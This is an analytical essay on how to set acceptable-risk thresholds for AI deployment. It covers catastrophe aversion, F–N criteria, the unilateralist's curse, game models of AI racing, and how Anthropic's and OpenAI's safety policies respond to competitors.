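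Cass Sunstein compares three hazards that each cause 200 expected deaths. The first is certain to kill 200 people, the second has an even chance of killing 400, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Sunstein would prioritize the third, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

Very large disasters can also destroy the institutions that compensate victims and encourage companies to be careful. Rheinberger and Treich note that courts would probably not be operating after a large asteroid impact. Insurance fails at much smaller losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that private insurers would cope, with some strain, with AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but that larger ones would be almost uninsurable.

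Separate failures also give people time to react. If a model causes a few deaths in January, its developer may be able to find the flaw and prevent the rest of the year's deaths. If the failures all happen at once, the developer has no such chance, and if they cause extinction, nobody is left to learn from them.

Public reaction is a less convincing reason. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission observed that people seem to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even when the small ones do more harm in total. A backlash does harm if it stops a useful technology. But Sunstein argues that rich countries already spend too much on preventing unlikely disasters because politicians respond to public fear. If people are afraid because they overestimate the probability, correcting that mistake may save more lives than a stricter limit would.

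### Why each death might count equally

Most of these arguments show that a disaster causes harm beyond the immediate deaths. Expected loss can include that harm without giving any death extra weight. If the joint failure of the million deployments led to another 500,000 deaths as hospitals and supply chains broke down, the expected loss would be 1.5 deaths a year instead of 1. To justify the slope of −2, the indirect harm would have to be roughly 20,000 times the direct harm, which is plausible only if the event endangered humanity's whole future.

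Once someone has counted the indirect harm, it is hard to see why the deaths themselves should count for more. A person who dies in a disaster loses no more than a person who dies alone. Giving extra weight to disasters can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator has enough money either to prevent ten separate deaths a year or to eliminate a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Eliminating the risk of the accident saves an average of one life a year. But if the regulator squares the number of deaths in each event, the accident counts as 0.001 × 1,000², or 1,000, and the separate deaths count as only 10. The regulator therefore eliminates the risk of the accident, and on average nine more people die each year than if it had prevented the separate deaths.

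### Keeney's result

Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that, if people's risks are independent, it is incompatible with a preference for spreading risk equally among people.

Suppose one person has a 3/4 chance of dying and another has an independent 1/4 chance. The chance that both die is 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/16. A policy that equalizes their risks gives each a 1/2 chance, which raises the chance that both die to 1/2 × 1/2, or 4/16. The expected number of deaths is still one, because the chance that neither dies rises by the same amount. Moving two independent risks closer together without changing their sum always makes it more likely that both people die, because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum grows as they get closer.

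AI failures are often correlated, so the assumption of independence matters. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, show that for two people the conflict between equalizing risks and avoiding joint deaths remains if equalizing leaves the correlation unchanged or increases it, but disappears if the correlation falls far enough. In the example, a correlation below −0.25 after the change would make a joint death less likely than before. If a coin toss decided which of the two died, each would have a 1/2 chance of dying and they could never die together.

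New technology may often push the correlation the other way. Bernard and colleagues describe a car navigation system that makes good and bad drivers more equally safe, but might also contain a software bug that makes it crash in every car on the same day. Similarly, if a health service gives every hospital the same AI model, patients everywhere get equally good care, but one flaw can harm them all. Using different models would limit the damage from any single flaw, but some patients would get a worse model than others.

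### What people say they prefer

Surveys mostly suggest that the public is not averse to catastrophes, although regulators sometimes cite such aversion to justify steep F–N lines. Of the 19 results on life-and-death choices that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show catastrophe acceptance (a preference for the riskier of two patterns with the same expected deaths), three show aversion and three are mixed.

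In a 1995 study of safety on the London Underground, researchers asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 67% thought the separate accidents were worse, while 20% thought the single accident was. 23% wanted to spend a safety budget on preventing large accidents rather than small ones.

The wording of a choice can change what people choose. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One program leads to 400 deaths for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. The certain result was chosen by 72% of people when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and by 22% when they were described as deaths. In a later study that mentioned both, 43% chose it.

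Fairness can also influence the answers. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton and colleagues (1982) reported that most respondents were catastrophe averse. Of 118 people, 100 approved of sacrificing one unidentified person to save 99 others, instead of exposing all 100 to independent 1% risks. But when Keller and Sarin (1988) repeated the question in *Equity in Social Risk*, 42 of 53 people preferred exposing all 100 to the independent risks.

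Keller and Sarin also asked how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Of the 53 respondents, 52 chose to give everyone a 10% chance of dying rather than give northerners a 5% chance and southerners 15%. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, because equal doses make the number of deaths slightly more variable. But the standard deviation is 3 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference nobody would notice. The respondents were almost certainly choosing the fairer option, so we can learn little from their answers about how people view catastrophes.

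*Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, a later study by Yeo, largely avoids this problem. In one version, a ship's captain can either save exactly 45 of 50 stranded people or take a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving none. If the captain saves 45, a lottery decides who is left behind, so each person has a 90% chance of survival either way. Respondents could say that the captain must choose the certain rescue, must choose the gamble, or may choose either, and the first answer was the least popular. However, about half the respondents failed an attention check, and the remaining 201, split between this case and a similar one about toxic gas, were too few to rule out an even division among the three answers.

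Attitudes also depend on the kind of danger. One study found that people were catastrophe averse about nuclear accidents, while another found that they were catastrophe accepting about road accidents. A study of 22 senior French officials found them strongly catastrophe averse, perhaps because they would have to answer for a disaster. People may feel about AI as they do about nuclear power, since they have little control over either.

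These surveys are weak evidence for any particular slope, and especially for limits on million-death events. Most asked about fewer than 1,000 people, and Yeo cautions that the results may not apply to tiny probabilities of very large losses. People also find it hard to imagine large numbers of deaths. If 1,000 deaths feel less than ten times as bad as 100, a preference for avoiding small accidents may reflect a failure of imagination more than a considered moral view. Still, regulators who want a steep line should not claim that the public supports it.

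### Why F–N limits can be inconsistent

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to F–N limits for reasons that apply whatever the slope. One is that passing depends only on the point where a hazard's curve is highest relative to the line. On the slope −1 line in the first table, a plant whose only possible accident kills 50 people once in 5,000 years is exactly at the limit and causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. Another plant's curve could follow the whole line, with accidents of every size up to a million deaths, and the plant would cause 0.14 expected deaths a year. Both plants pass, although the second causes 14 times as many expected deaths.

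Their more serious objection is that the verdict can depend on how someone groups the hazards. If two systems are each exactly at their limit, the combined system should be exactly at the combined limit. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give a counterexample with a limit of 1/N for each system:

| | Accidents that kill 10 or more, per year | Limit | Accidents that kill 100 or more, per year | Limit |
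|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| System 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both together | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Each system alone has no room for more risk. Together, they reach at most 55% of their combined limit, so their owner could increase the frequency of every accident by about 80% and still comply. If the regulator kept the limit at 1/N for the pair, they would fail, because 0.11 exceeds the limit of 0.1. The danger is the same in both cases. An AI developer could face the same problem when deciding whether to draw one curve for each model or one for all its products.

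### Disutility and the worst cases

Evans and Verlander recommend minimizing expected disutility, which is the average harm from accidents on a scale that the regulator chooses. A simple scale counts an accident with N deaths as N^α units of harm. If α is 1, every death counts equally, and if α is greater than 1, deaths in larger accidents count for more. Expected harm can be added across systems, so grouping them differently does not change the total. The regulator also has to state openly how much worse a large accident is.

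Another option is to limit the average loss in the worst cases, known as conditional value at risk. For the worst 1% of years, this is the average number of deaths in the 1% of years with the most deaths. If the million deployments fail together, the disaster happens in one in 10,000 of those years, so the average is 1,000,000/10,000, or 100 deaths. If they fail independently, the worst 1% of years have four or more deaths each and average 4.4.

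The table compares several measures. For disutility, each separate death counts as its own accident.

| Measure | Failing separately | Failing together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Expected disutility, α = 0.84 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Expected disutility, α = 1.1 | 1 | 4 |
| Expected disutility, α = 2 | 1 | 1 million |
| Expected deaths plus two standard deviations | 3 | 2,001 |
| Average deaths in the worst 1% of years | 4.4 | 100 |
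| Average deaths in the worst one-in-a-million years | 9.1 | 1 million |

The value of 0.84 comes from a study of choices about road accidents that killed a few people. It would count a million deaths as only about 110,000, so applying such estimates far beyond the scale of the accidents studied can be badly misleading. Even a small increase from 1 to 1.1 makes the joint failure four times as bad as the separate ones.

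Conditional value at risk is easier to interpret because the result is a number of deaths, but it ignores how deaths are distributed within the worst cases. A 1-in-100 chance of 100 deaths in a year and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both average 100 deaths over the worst 1% of years. A regulator who wants to treat those two dangers differently must look at a smaller share of years, and developers have hardly any evidence about what happens in the worst year in a million.

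It also fails Evans and Verlander's consistency test. The worst years of two independent hazards rarely coincide, so two systems that are each at their limit will usually be below the sum of those limits when assessed together. This matters less if the aim is to protect hospitals or insurers from an unmanageable year, because spreading risk across unrelated hazards does help with that. Expected disutility is the better measure for comparing the total harm from different releases.

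### Each person's prospects or the pattern of outcomes

Philosophers and economists disagree about whether to judge a risk by each person's chances beforehand or by who is alive afterwards. Rheinberger and Treich illustrate the dispute with a coin toss that decides the fate of two people, here called Anna and Ben.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Anna's chance of dying | Ben's chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
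| Shared fate | Both live | Both die | 50% | 50% |
| Coin picks the victim | Ben dies | Anna dies | 50% | 50% |
| Ben is the victim | Ben dies | Ben dies | 0% | 100% |

Expected deaths are the same under all three policies, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis treats the policies alike if it uses one value for every statistical life. People who judge policies by each person's prospects and want to help the worst-off object to making Ben the victim, but they see no difference between the shared fate and letting the coin pick the victim. They cannot be catastrophe averse, because each person's chances do not depend on whether others die at the same time.

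People who judge by outcomes can distinguish the shared fate from the other two policies, but they disagree about whether it is better. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes will prefer the shared fate, because Anna and Ben always end up equally well off, while someone who is catastrophe averse will prefer that exactly one of them dies.

The case for judging by prospects is that catastrophe aversion can make everyone's chances worse. A regulator who uses α = 1.1 would prefer a million deployments that fail separately to a million that fail together, even if each separate deployment were three times as likely to kill its user. If each person cared only about their own survival, all million users would object. Defenders of outcomes can reply that when the coin picks the victim, we already know that one person will die and the other will live, and it seems odd to ignore that inequality just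 because we don't yet know which is which.

Another problem with judging by outcomes is that formulas sensitive to catastrophes can make the value of a policy depend on people it does not affect. The decision to release a model in one country might then depend on how many people an unrelated earthquake could kill in another.

Each person's prospects seem the better starting point for deployment thresholds, provided that they include more than the chance of being killed. A disaster might also leave a person bereaved, without medical care or in a country that no longer functions. Counting those harms gives a regulator good reason to set a stricter limit for a million deployments that could fail together. How much stricter depends on evidence about how societies recover from disasters.

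## When several developers decide separately

A developer can weigh harms and benefits carefully, hold back a dangerous system and still protect nobody if a competitor releases a similar one. The public faces the combined result of several developers' decisions, which can be worse than any of them intended, even if they all want what is best for the world.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that five developers have each built a system that is too dangerous to release, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases is

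1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 41%

When any member of a group can take a step alone that affects everyone, the most optimistic member can end up deciding for the whole group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but a single landowner, Thomas Austin, started a plague by releasing them in 1859.

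If N developers each err independently with probability p, the probability that at least one errs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table also shows what happens if the developers make the same mistakes.

| Developers | Independent errors | Half of each developer's errors shared by all | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |

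AI developers are probably somewhere in the middle, since their models and tests have a lot in common.

The curse works in reverse when an action needs everyone's agreement. If a worthwhile pause requires all five developers to take part, and each independently has a 90% chance of recognizing its value, all five will join only 59% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare such cases to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

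### Remedies and their costs

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should act alone rarely enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. Developers could start by sharing their test results and reasoning. This takes time, the results may help attackers, and the developers may still disagree.

Developers could also correct for the curse without talking to each other, much as experienced bidders at an auction offer less than they think an item is worth because the winner has probably overestimated it. In one of the paper's examples, two developers should each release only if the estimated benefit is more than about half a typical error. With four developers, the estimated benefit should be at least as large as a typical error. To calculate its threshold, a developer has to know roughly how many others could release a similar system.

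*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that fully rational developers would make such a correction automatically. Suppose a system is as likely to be safe as not, and five developers' tests each give the right answer 75% of the time. A developer whose result is "safe" should ask why nobody else has released the system. If the other four results were all "unsafe", the chance that the system is safe is only 1 in 28. But if every developer holds back for this reason, the lack of a release no longer indicates what the others found. The stable solution is for each developer with a favorable result to release only some of the time, at random, which real companies are unlikely to do.

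A vote works better than letting each developer decide alone. If three of the five developers must approve a release, and their errors are independent, the chance of releasing the dangerous system falls from 41% to 0.9%. If their errors are identical, the chance stays at 10%. Deciding who should vote is harder. A company that thought advanced AI too dangerous to build has no system to release, so limiting the vote to developers that have one excludes some of the most cautious people. It also excludes the public, who bear most of the risk.

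Conformity can also suppress good decisions. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle of conformity might not have improved history overall, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. The objection is persuasive for whistleblowing and most scientific research, where society can survive the failures and keep the successes. It is much weaker for a release that could cause irreversible, large-scale harm.

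### How small additions become a large total

Because each release raises the baseline for the next, additions that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable total. Suppose a regulator lets each release add up to 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, compared with the systems already on sale. Five developers each release four models a year, all at the limit. If the risks are independent and nobody withdraws a model, the yearly chance is about 2% after one year and nearly 10% after five, even though every release complied. A lower limit per release only slows the increase, unless the regulator also restricts the number of releases.

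If the regulator instead compared each new total with the risk before the first release, the second model would already break the limit.

The choice of baseline matters even more when models are substitutes. Suppose attackers need only one capable model, so the first release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points and later releases do not raise it further.

| Baseline | Risk attributed to each developer | Sum for five developers | Actual increase |
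|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' models are on sale | 0 | 0 | 5 points |
| No such model is on sale | 5 points | 25 points | 5 points |

Neither baseline gives the right total. After all five developers have released, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing. A regulator could make the shares add up by assigning 1 point to each developer, but only a joint decision would reduce the danger.

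If developers use the first baseline before anyone has released, their expectations can become self-fulfilling. Each developer releases because it expects the others to, and their releases add the 5 points of risk even though each developer calculated that its own would add none.

### When pausing is an equilibrium

The unilateralist's curse affects even altruists, but real developers also gain from being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause for safety. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. Both states lose C in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

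Racing also improves the odds of winning. At the paper's lower level of technological uncertainty, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses wins about 82% of the time. The table shows one side's payoff in this case, calculated with the paper's formula.

| Choices | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
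| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

An outcome is an equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. At C = 1, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. At C = 10, pausing is always better. At C = 4, each side does best by matching its rival, so a joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on whether each side trusts the other to pause.

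Roussel and colleagues name four cases. The ranges of C below come from their formulas. In the last column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice.

| Case | Equilibrium | Equal rivals | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | – |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | – | 1.4 to 3.6 |
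| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A clear lead therefore makes pausing the only equilibrium at a much lower cost of catastrophe, but at C = 2 or 3 it rules out a joint pause that equal rivals could sustain.

The 15% figure is a loose reading of expert surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, and an older survey in which the estimated chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%. None of these figures converts into 15%. Both surveys also covered advanced AI in general, not the risk that racing adds.

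Even with a 1% risk instead of 15%, pausing is the model's only equilibrium for equal rivals once C exceeds 4.2. This is because the model assumes that the speed gained by racing is proportional to the risk taken, so a pause that removes little risk also causes little delay. In reality, a company could lose a year's lead by pausing and remove hardly any risk, so the model is too favorable to a moratorium when the risk is low.

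The model also has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. They argue that losing control is increasingly seen as harmful, citing polls, safety summits and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Researchers and the public may have become more concerned without changing what governments see as their interest.

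### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic's safety policy is the clearest case of a company changing its threshold because of its rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". The company would have to pause if those measures were not ready.

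A footnote in Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its own restrictions in some circumstances. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces how this exception grew. The 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would have to urge the US government to act.

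Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept existing protections against chemical and biological misuse in place. But it moved two of the company's commitments to the industry recommendations: security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights, and making a strong case for safety once AI can automate AI research.

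Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's policy change as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict future requirements and could lower them if rivals did less. Now it starts with weaker requirements and raises them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic argues that the public cares about the total risk from all developers, which no single company can control. If a careful developer pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

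It also gave three practical reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they were poor evidence for persuading others to act. Governments had moved slowly. A RAND report had concluded that the highest level of security was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The argument depends on the claims that rivals would continue during a pause and that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. The first claim is plausible, but the second is much harder to test, and it is a convenient belief for a company that earns money by staying at the frontier. Every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if all of them accept it, none of them will pause.

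In place of the implied pause, the policy has three commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, words them as follows:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
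- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" means able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, so the first two commitments apply only once AI is very advanced. None of the three commitments requires a delay when several developers are about equally far along and at least one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic considers likely. In the policy, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but it does not promise one.

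If Anthropic judges the industry's risk to be high and goes ahead partly on the marginal-risk argument that rivals pose similar dangers, it must also publish what it knows about those rivals' models and safeguards and what it has done to alert the public. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These disclosures could reveal that total risk is growing, but they do not limit it.

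### GovAI's objections and partial defense

Williams and Freund think dropping the public promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying the release would have less effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding the same transparency.

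The critics' most effective argument accepts Anthropic's claim that the problem is one of collective action. If so, they say, the company should push harder for regulation than it seemed to be doing. It could also have made more commitments that do not depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for the most capable models.

Even so, they became more positive after studying the policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. If the company had kept the promise and then used the clause, it would have had an incentive to claim that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do, with regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

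The goals have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. However, Anthropic both set this goal and judged the result, and Williams and Freund see this as the weakness of the whole arrangement.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. That makes future coordination harder, between companies and with governments. In the race model, this matters most in the Trust case, where a joint pause depends on each side believing the other.

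Pressure on the policy has since increased. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, Anthropic activated part of it in November, shortly before a planned stock-market listing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, accused the company of racing toward AI that can build itself.

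### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI kept its requirements but can relax them after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

This is narrower than Anthropic's old footnote, which also covered rivals that were about to cross a threshold. Waiting for an actual release avoids self-fulfilling expectations.

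The last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of its least careful competitor's, but it allows a slow decline. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 50% of attacks, and OpenAI lowers its own from 95% to 60%. If another company has a similar clause, it can now go down to 61%. Such clauses don't require the companies to raise their safeguards again. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards at least encourages stronger ones.

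### Calls to "pace the frontier"

In September 2026, leaders of both companies called for the industry to be ready to slow down together. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules for the most capable models and compatible international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. Lehane added that if developers cannot meet a safety standard without slowing down, they should put the standard first.

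Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they are willing or required to hold one back. This is a good reason to distrust a marginal-risk calculation that treats rivals' behavior as given, because a law or an agreement could change that behavior.

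The calls have so far led mainly to proposals, such as Anthropic's draft bill and OpenAI's shared capability thresholds, and to decisions by individual companies, such as holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including two on independent safety assessors and AI auditors, and Amodei's sequel sets out principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps by Anthropic. None of this yet requires a competitor to slow down or quantifies the total risk. OpenAI reported a competitive disadvantage after its September pause, as the race model predicts for a side that pauses alone.

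### Ways to limit the total

A shared risk budget would divide a fixed total among developers. If society accepted a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe from AI, five developers could each have 0.2%. One developer's release would then no longer raise the next developer's allowance. Companies could trade their shares, as power companies trade emission permits. A developer that withdrew a model from its own servers would free its share, but published weights would use up part of the budget permanently.

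The main difficulty with a shared risk budget is measuring each developer's risk. Each has a reason to estimate low, and if all of them underestimate threefold, a total estimated at 1% is really 3%. Aviation regulators could divide their limit among 100 kinds of failure because they had accident records and authority over every manufacturer. A budget would also need rules for newcomers, or existing companies could use it to keep competitors out. Where models are substitutes, dividing the risk makes little sense, and the developers would have to decide together whether anyone should release.

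A regulator with power over all developers could make that decision and check their estimates against each other. In the five-developer example, a regulator with the same 10% error rate would approve a dangerous system 10% of the time instead of 41%, but it could also block a safe system that at least one developer would have released. Bostrom and colleagues warn that national regulators can recreate the curse between countries, since the most permissive country is the most likely to allow a release.

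Anthropic also thinks that independent third parties should ultimately judge developers' safety arguments, under standards harmonized across countries. It adds that developers who follow common rules would not need to protect their models from theft by each other.

Conditional commitments need no new law, so companies could adopt them soonest. They can turn a joint race into a joint pause in the Trust case, but they cannot help in Preemption, where each side would rather race even if the other paused. They are also fragile if they require every rival to take part. If each of four rivals has an independent 80% chance of giving convincing evidence of its safety, all four will do so only 41% of the time. A commitment that took effect once most leading developers had joined would be easier to trigger, as with treaties that enter into force after a set number of countries ratify them. On those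 terms, each developer could promise to stay within its share of a common budget, and a regulator could later make the shares binding.
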